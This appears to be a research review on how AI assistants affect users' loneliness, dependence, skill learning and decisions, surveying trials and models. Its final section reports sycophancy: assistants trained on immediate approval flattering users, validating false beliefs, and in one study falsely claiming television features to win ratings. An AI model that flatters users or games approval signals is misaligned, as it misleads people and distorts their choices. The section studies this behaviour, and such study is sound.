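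People may have talked longer with the engaging voice because they liked it, since the researchers did not ask whether they had meant to talk for less time. The link between heavy use and loneliness is consistent with displacement or habit formation but does not establish either.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Google DeepMind researchers, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Their growing closeness to the model depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory of earlier conversations did not make the model more appealing. Familiarity from repeated use could be the start of a habit, but five days of scheduled sessions cannot show whether people would have come back unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues also found that seeking advice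 from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people, which is one way displacement could start.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested displacement more directly by taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Of these, 84 per cent said they used it most for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in participants' past conversations, so they were not mainly people looking for company.

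The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Giving the control group a short break made it harder for participants to guess what result the researchers expected.

The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, this would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). Their working time, emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

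Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or brainstormed with colleagues instead of with ChatGPT. In about 8 per cent of the written answers, participants mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 19 per cent, they described seeking more contact in general, and in another 42 per cent they reported little or no change in their social lives.

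An hour of video on a feed takes an hour that a person could have spent with friends, but a question to an assistant may take ten seconds and replace a phone call. Consistent with this, the benefit of the break did not depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day, but it was larger for those who had had their accounts for longer. A developer who looked for problems only among the heaviest users would probably miss much of this effect.

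The estimate for loneliness is fragile. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. Statistically significant results tend to be overestimates when a study is too small to detect the effect reliably. Zhao and colleagues also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the survey waves together, although the planned method gave similar estimates. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74 per cent of the control group. The increase in social contact is somewhat more convincing, because it also appeared in participants' daily reports and grew as the break went on.

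Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people answered that survey, so the larger gap is weak evidence that the benefit had grown. But it does suggest that the benefit did not vanish as soon as people could use AI again.

The evidence for habit formation depends on the measure. People who had given up AI for two weeks reported spending less time on it afterwards than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups. The two-week group's recorded use had dropped by about 68 minutes per fortnight, or less than five minutes a day, with a wide margin of error. The records omit other assistants and may cover too few people to detect a modest effect. Participants may also have understated their use because they thought they should have cut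 back. In the social media experiment, by contrast, recorded use stayed lower for weeks after the payments stopped.

Displacement would involve an internality if users overlooked the company they were giving up. That is plausible, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe is probably not thinking about the conversation she would have had with her mother. Her mistake would then be unawareness, not present bias. But the researchers did not ask participants to predict how a break would affect them, or whether they would take another one unpaid. Some may have knowingly given up company for convenience and been content to do so. The absence of a clear gain in general wellbeing is consistent with this, though the study could also have been too small to detect one.

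Giving up AI also affects a person's colleagues and relatives, who lose time when asked for help but may enjoy being asked. A survey of the person who gave up AI does not capture these externalities.

### Who will stop for $40 a week

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. That is about $23 per hour of lost use for someone who uses AI for 15 minutes a day, the minimum to qualify, and less than $3 per hour for someone who uses it for two hours a day. Most people whose jobs depend on AI would have refused. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people, of whom 1,250 met all the criteria, which also included using a particular browser.

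The selection of participants matters most for judging whether a break is worthwhile. Suppose that two weeks without AI gives everyone company worth $30 a week, but half of users lose help worth $20 a week and the other half lose help worth $100. The first half are $10 a week better off and the second half $70 worse off, an average loss of $30. Yet if people consider only the help they would lose, a trial that pays $40 recruits only the first half, so its results show a gain for every participant.

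Selection could have raised or lowered the measured effect on loneliness itself. Some people may have accepted the offer because they already wanted to cut down, and they may have had more to gain than most. Those most attached to AI may have refused any such offer, although they might have benefited even more. Zhao and colleagues consider abstinence impractical for most people because AI is so useful, and suggest instead that assistants should support contact between people. For instance, an assistant could suggest that the user ask a colleague who knows the project.

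Researchers could also detect present bias by asking people twice, once in advance and once on the day, how much they would need to be paid to give up AI. Suppose someone asked a week ahead would give up AI for one day for $6, paid after that day. If her present-bias parameter β is 0.8, she would want $6/0.8 = $7.50 if asked that morning, because she would lose the use of AI immediately but still have to wait for the money. Researchers cannot detect this difference from a single price agreed before the break.

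### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Researchers associate addiction with wanting something more while enjoying it less, and some now apply the word to chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described themselves as addicted or feared they were. Some were absorbed in role-play, some were attached to a chatbot companion, and others could not stop asking questions. The team compared the entries with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, according to a University of British Columbia statement, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The lead author, Karen Shen, calls the paper the first to make a strong case for AI addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour an addiction framework,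 mainly because of clinical observations of vulnerable people.

Dolan (2026), *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a more cautious review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence falls short of showing either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Attachment in the strict sense means that a person seeks to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Problematic use means losing control, letting the activity crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not meet that standard by itself. The review is not exhaustive, and the records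 of its original literature search had not survived, so it is better at exposing loose use of terms than at ruling out addiction.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to how researchers measure supposed AI addiction. They count at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use, and warn that such scales can classify intensive everyday use as a disorder. There is no official psychiatric diagnosis, but Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, find that many studies adopt the addiction framework. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the evidence on compulsive use without proposing a new diagnosis.

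The sceptics have the better case on whether this is addiction. Kirk and colleagues themselves note that a larger dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas their warmest model put people off. They also found no sign of the harm that marks severe dependence, although their trial was not designed to study the most vulnerable users. Reddit posts from people who already call themselves addicted cannot show how common the problem is.

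But internalities do not depend on a diagnosis of addiction. A person who deletes a companion app in the morning and reinstalls it at night has reversed her own earlier decision, whether or not a psychiatrist would call her addicted. Accounts of conflict and relapse are therefore fairly good evidence that some users have self-control problems. Overuse far below any clinical threshold can also create an internality. Conversely, someone deeply attached to a chatbot may still endorse the attachment on reflection.

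Many users seem to mean something different by dependence from what existing scales measure. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who described themselves as dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. They used chatbots more often than the others and agreed strongly that they did so to make life easier, but most did not say they used them to manage their feelings. Across the whole sample, people associated dependence with constant use, efficiency, delegation and a sense that their own abilities were declining.

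## Models and trials of AI help that replaces learning

The loss of ability that those young users describe is easier to test than loneliness, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can do. Learning is also the clearest case of a choice that present bias could distort, because an assistant saves users effort now but leaves them without the skill that the effort would have built.

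A lower score on an unaided test shows that using AI help left the person less able to do the work alone, but not that they gave this loss too little weight when they chose to use the help. For example, a programmer can reasonably skip learning a tool she will use only once, even though she will then score badly on a test about it.

### How an unused AI can do harm

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who can do her work herself or hand it to AI. In each period she chooses between a short project, which pays 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which pays nothing now but a larger amount next period, with a present value of G. If her skill is high, every project succeeds. If her skill is low, a project succeeds with probability pN when she works alone and with a higher probability, pA, when AI does the work. Working alone on either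 project lets her move to high skill next period, while using AI leaves her skill low.

She also finds it hard to pass up immediate rewards. Her payoff in a period is

r − α(τ − r)² + later return

Here r is the immediate return she expects from her choice, τ (tau) is the largest immediate return available, and α (alpha) measures how hard self-control is for her. Because of the square, resisting twice as much temptation is four times as hard.

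Fudenberg and Levine state their results as formulas, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let pN = 0.5, pA = 0.8, G = 1.55 and α = 0.8. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.5 to a low-skilled researcher, who has no temptation to resist if she chooses it. The long project is worth 0.5 × 1.55 − 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.575, so she chooses that. Once AI is available, the most tempting option is a short project done by AI, with an expected return of 0.8, and she has to resist it to choose anything else.

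| Choice at low skill | Payoff without AI on offer | Payoff with AI on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.5 | 0.428 |
| Long project, alone | 0.575 | 0.263 |
| Short project, done by AI | – | 0.8 |
| Long project, done by AI | – | 0.728 |

AI has the best payoff in the table, but a patient researcher still does not use it. At high skill she can earn 1 in every period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, her average payoff gives this period a weight of 0.1 and all later periods together a weight of 0.9. Working alone now is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.428 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9428, compared with 0.8 for always using AI. If AI did not exist, she would get 0.1 × 0.575 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9575. The availability of AI makes her slightly worse off and moves her from the long project to the short one, although she never uses it. Fudenberg and Levine call this switch "reversal".

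The switch depends on the cost of self-control rising with the square of the temptation. The offer of AI lowers the value of the short project by 0.072 and the long one by 0.312, because the long project gives her nothing now and she has to resist the full temptation of 0.8. If the cost rose in proportion to the temptation, both projects would lose 0.24, so she would still be worse off but their order would stay the same.

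In this example the researcher loses the better project but still gains the skill, since she learns from either project. If she is less patient, with δ at 0.6 and G unchanged, working alone is worth 0.771, so she gives short projects to AI in every period and never gains the skill. Without AI she would have learned it, and her average payoff would have been 0.83 instead of 0.8. Fudenberg and Levine call this "discouragement".

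But going without the skill does not always leave her worse off. If δ is 0.6 and self-control is easier (α = 0.3), she gives the long project to AI, stays unskilled and gets 1.048, compared with 1.03 without AI. The AI's higher success rate now is worth more to her than the skill would have been later. The gain from learning also shrinks as AI gets better. As pA approaches 1, a low-skilled person with AI does as well on short projects as an expert.

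If resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, an AI assistant can harm a student even when she doesn't use it. The beta-delta formula leaves out this harm, because in it the option to delegate an essay doesn't affect her utility tonight unless she takes it. A model that includes the harm implies that putting the assistant out of reach helps more than warning her about lost practice. None of the experiments below separately measures the harm from an AI that people resist using, so they don't test this part of the theory.

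### When AI pushes people to learn

Fudenberg and Levine also find that AI can lead someone to acquire a skill that she would otherwise have avoided because of the temptations it brings. An expert can always get a quick success, so she gives up more by taking on a long project than a beginner, whose quick projects often fail.

When a long project is very valuable (G = 4) and the self-control problem is severe (α = 3.7), a low-skilled researcher without AI gets 0.5 × 4 − 3.7 × 0.5² = 1.075 from long projects. If she became an expert, she would be so tempted that she would do short projects and get 1, so she stays low-skilled. With AI, quick success tempts her at low skill too. The most she can get at that skill level is then 0.832, by letting AI do the long project, so becoming an expert is now the better choice.

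She learns because AI has made the alternative worse, and she is worse off overall. With δ at 0.9, her average payoff falls from 1.075 to about 0.917. AI also encourages learning in this way only when the delayed reward is large. In Fudenberg and Levine's case for very patient people, G must exceed 1/pN + 1/pA, which is 3.25 here. The result is mainly a warning against measuring an assistant's value by skill alone, since a person can end up more skilled but worse off.

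In the model, a person either uses AI for the whole task or doesn't use it at all, and she learns nothing from using it. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the model cannot represent a tutor. Finding out whether real AI help prevents learning requires experiments.

### Chess players with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied on-demand help among people who had already chosen to learn something difficult. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They trained online at home for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

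*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes two randomly assigned groups that used almost the same program. Everyone played against a chess engine set to their own level. At critical moments, the program alerted players that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. One group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

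Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the help button improved by 64 per cent and players with it by 30 per cent. The button group had played better during training but did worse when tested without help. The magazine Knowledge at Wharton adds that the gap remained in tests several weeks later.

Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training feel less rewarding. Playing fewer games cannot explain the whole gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, it would have fallen from 64 to about 49 per cent, not to 30. The rest presumably comes from what happened within the games. Asking for help did harm on problems that were difficult for the player but within reach, and made little difference on problems that were trivial or far too hard.

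The players' requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Yet they told the researchers they knew the button was bad for their chess. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for most of this overuse, and these players would have learned little from a candid answer about the consequences. Stronger players also overused the button. Those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having it, but still lost something.

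This is probably the best evidence so far of a self-control problem with AI help, but it does not measure the problem. Players did not say in advance how often they meant to press the button, so nobody can compare their presses with their plans. Some of what they told the researchers came after training had ended, when it was easy to feel regret. A leaderboard also ranked players partly on performance, which may have given them another reason to want the best move. Habit would explain the rise in requests about as well as present bias would.

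Glessmer reports that when the researchers asked which kind of training players would choose next time, 40 per cent of the button group picked "no tips", the most common choice. They were choosing in advance, with no difficult position in front of them, and Glessmer reads the answer as a wish to avoid temptation. However, players gave up nothing by answering this way, and "no tips" would also have removed the alerts, so some may have been tired of being interrupted.

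Both groups improved more than club players who did not take part, so the button removed much of the benefit of training but not all of it. Chess software does not harm learning in general. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites earlier research in which training against chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, and suggests that this training worked because the computer replaced the opponent and left the thinking to the player.

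### Practice problems in mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students that, unlike the chess trial, included a group without AI. According to PsyPost, it took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. The group without AI practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model, GPT-4, but followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers.

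During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had never had it, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group. Withholding the answers therefore prevented most of the harm but did not produce extra learning, so practice scores were a poor guide to what students had learned.

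These students seem to have been less aware of the problem than the chess players. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. An assistant could correct a student's estimate by giving her a problem to solve alone.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults who were learning a tool they might use at work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. All then took a quiz without AI.

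The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). The widely quoted figure of 17 per cent is a gap of 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the higher score and a large difference at 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them.

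Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
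| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. If their questions caused the higher scores, using the AI like a tutor brought a large benefit for little extra time. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

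The low scores are not good evidence of present bias either. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could, so participants who let the assistant write the code were following instructions. The experiment does show that people can learn much less from a task when they do it quickly, even if they have years of programming experience. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with tools that write code unprompted, because some participants had spent minutes thinking about what to ask and may have learned from that.

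### Experiments in which AI increased learning

An experiment with essays had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. A random half could use any AI tool, and about 68 per cent of them did. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without help.

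Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3 per cent. The gain of 0.27 standard deviations is enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile, and about three-quarters of it remained a week later. The essays they wrote with AI were hardly better than the other students' essays, but those they wrote without it a week later were clearer and kept closer to the question.

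Free access to a chatbot harmed the Turkish students but helped these students, probably in part because they used it differently. At Middlebury, 57 per cent of students with access used it to explain concepts, the most common use, and 31 per cent used it to draft text. Students with access spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching. Those who mostly had AI do the work for them lost the improvement in their essays when they had to write alone. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI this way, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between programmers.

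The tests also measured different things. In Turkey, AI could solve the same kind of problem that was later on the exam, so it replaced the practice students needed. At Middlebury, AI could do some of the writing, but students still had to remember the facts. The researchers also told them to expect tests and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. One session under these conditions is little evidence of how delegating essays for a year would affect someone's writing.

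Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. Gains often came from designs that used AI as a coach. Learning often fell where AI could do the practice for the learner, as in the Turkish experiment (−0.19). An assistant that refused to help students at all would therefore do more harm than good on average, at least in settings like these.

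Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested whether students do better if they have to read before using an AI tutor. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 students had 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook for a test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. Some had only the text, some had the tutor throughout, and some got it after ten minutes. The researchers predicted that the delay would help, because students would otherwise turn to the tutor too soon.

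The results did not support their expectation that a delay would help. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two tutor groups is uncertain (p = 0.066). Students with free access read for almost six minutes before asking anything, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could, and Fischer and colleagues suggest that the wait had interrupted their learning by letting confusion build up.

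Students without the tutor thought it best to read for about 17 minutes before using one. The delay brought students closer to what they believed was right, but they did worse than students who were free to ignore the delay. Fischer and colleagues warn that paternalistic limits based on such beliefs can backfire. Students can be mistaken about how learning works even when they plan in advance.

However, students in this laboratory faced little temptation. They could not finish early or open another website, and they had no assignment to hand over to the tutor, so using it did not give them more free time. The measure of reading effort also excludes anything a student read after her first question. The experiment shows that free access to a tutor can work well for people already sitting down to study. Even among these students, the gains seemed to go to those who said they rarely procrastinated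 and did not mind boredom, although the samples were too small to be sure.

### Homework over months and years

Students who finish their homework faster with AI gain free time, which participants in the laboratory did not. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months as they took up AI at different times. After students started using it, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their time spent on homework fell by 30 per cent. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores on entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18 and 24 per cent respectively, with the full drop appearing after about two years.

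The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did just as well in exams and got better homework marks. But about 81 per cent of those who had used AI for more than five months finished in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users.

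Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the estimates depend on the assumption that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. A student who is losing interest in school might, for that reason alone, take up AI, rush her homework and do worse in exams. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from the maths program ALEKS and reaches a similar conclusion, that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them.

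Homework marks and time saved improve immediately, but most of the effect on entrance exams comes later, so a developer who ran a month-long trial would miss it. Homework marks also become misleading, because among AI users with above-average marks, higher marks predicted worse exam results.

### Tutor-like and finished answers

Teachers faced the same choice long before chatbots. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) treats it as a case of what education researchers call the assistance dilemma, the tension between giving support and withholding it so that people learn. The experiments suggest that a tutor-like answer is better when the user wants to be able to do the task herself later and could, with effort, manage the step she is asking about. If either condition fails, there is little reason to withhold the answer.

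The chess players lost little by asking about moves that were trivial or far beyond them. Shen and Tamkin applied a similar principle in their study design. In a pilot, several programmers without AI got stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60 per cent finished in time. The researchers then added syntax hints so that participants could concentrate on learning Trio. An assistant could similarly write the routine parts of a program and ask the user to attempt the new part.

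Delaying an answer is also different from answering like a tutor. Hamsa Bastani recommends making students wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, but the chess trial did not test this. The Berlin trial tested a longer wait and found no benefit. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more help when each request cost less, and those who asked did worse after the AI was removed. Raising that cost would therefore probably reduce requests, including useful ones, and would burden everyone who still asks.

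Guidance can change how people use AI with less burden on them. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials with a course assistant for econometrics students in Chile. Encouraging students to use it had no effect on their midterm results. Showing them how to use it as a tutor raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. Such advice suits students who don't know how to learn with AI. The chess players already knew what they were doing wrong, so they would probably have needed a limit as well as advice.

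For a user who only wants the output, the time saved outweighs the lost learning. Someone who has to fix one Trio script and will never use the library again gains nothing from a quiz score of 65 per cent, and would lose time if the assistant insisted on teaching her. An expert may also have nothing to learn from doing the task again. Fudenberg and Levine favour training rules and staged access for beginners, but regard AI as valuable to people once they have the relevant skill.

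A user who types "just give me the answer" may want only the answer, or may be a committed learner who is stuck. The chess players wanted to improve and still pressed the button. An assistant could therefore ask a user at the start of a course what she wants to learn, and offer to give hints first on the exercises she names and finished answers on everything else.

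## Experiments on flattering answers

A student who has written her own essay may still ask an assistant whether it is any good. Praise would please her tonight, but criticism might lead her to do more work tonight and get a better mark later. An assistant that praises a weak draft is sycophantic: it agrees with, flatters or validates the user beyond what the facts support. A common training method rewards answers that people approve of when they read them, which can make assistants sycophantic even if their developers don't want this.

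### How training on approval rewards flattery

Developers refine a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may measure accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine which answers score highest.

Suppose that two replies to the student's draft are competing, with invented scores. A candid reply, which points out that the second half repeats the first, scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for approval. A flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

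2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w

The candid reply scores 0.5 higher than the other reply at a weight of 0.3, and 0.5 lower at a weight of 0.5. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update caused GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

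Before launch, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later called the launch a mistake, added tests for sycophancy, and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

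The episode shows that a trial based on immediate approval can miss a fault that becomes obvious within days. It is weaker evidence about the fault's cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence linking sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is observational.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of feedback timing. Simulated customers asked a shopping assistant about products whose details only the assistant could see. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked what she needed. If the product was suitable, her score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

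When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true scores fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one case the assistant claimed two televisions had a resolution that neither had. When customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, satisfaction and true scores rose together. Another language model played the customers during training, although the assistant trained on delayed ratings also did better in a study with real people. These customers were misinformed, not impatient, so the experiment shows that immediate approval can push training in the wrong direction even without present bias.

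Ratings from real users also miss some harms. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They flagged those that risked distorting a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. Flagged conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were far below average when users had already acted on the assistant's scripts or moral verdicts, often with regret, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Users apparently give lower ratings for this kind of harm only once they notice it.

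Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common harmful answers were, so training on preferences does not always make the problem worse. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues argue from existing research that developers should stop treating what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what benefits them.

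### Advice about personal conflicts

Flattery could do particular damage when someone has quarrelled with a friend and wants to know who was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI assistants endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases when tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

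Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

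| Effect of flattery compared with disapproval | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% and +15% | +9% |

Making amends meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

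Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Participants seem not to have noticed, since they described the flattering model as fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one. Telling participants that a human had written the reply did not change how much it swayed them.

The live chats give less clear evidence that flattery made people's judgement worse. The disapproving model condemned every user's conduct, even if the user had behaved well, so some flattered users may have been right to feel less inclined to apologise. The imagined conflicts came with an outside verdict, though only from a Reddit forum. All three experiments measured what people intended or wrote that day, not whether they later made up with the other person.

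### Advice on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether flattery distorts a much wider range of choices, most with real money at stake. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger, or what tax someone owes. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

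The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. To test whether this entrenched people's views, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. A chatbot that only reinforced what people already thought would have widened the gap.

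| Condition | Extra chance of raising an argument if it supports the user | Share of arguments that support the user | Gap between the two groups' choices (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 29 points | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 59 points | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned towards a high number and those who had leaned low by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The first group chose lower numbers than they would have without the chat, and the second group did the reverse. Extra sycophancy almost cancelled this effect, but it did not make the gap wider than it was with no chat.

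Flattery therefore did move people towards their leanings, but something else in the conversations had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Conlon and Schwardmann think it was information. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some arguments on the other side, so she may learn more from the minority of arguments that oppose her than from the majority that support her. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Longer thinking is a less likely explanation, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people took more time.

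Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10 per cent predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did.

Participants did not want the extra flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that users have no strong desire for more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, with no significant trend since 2024.

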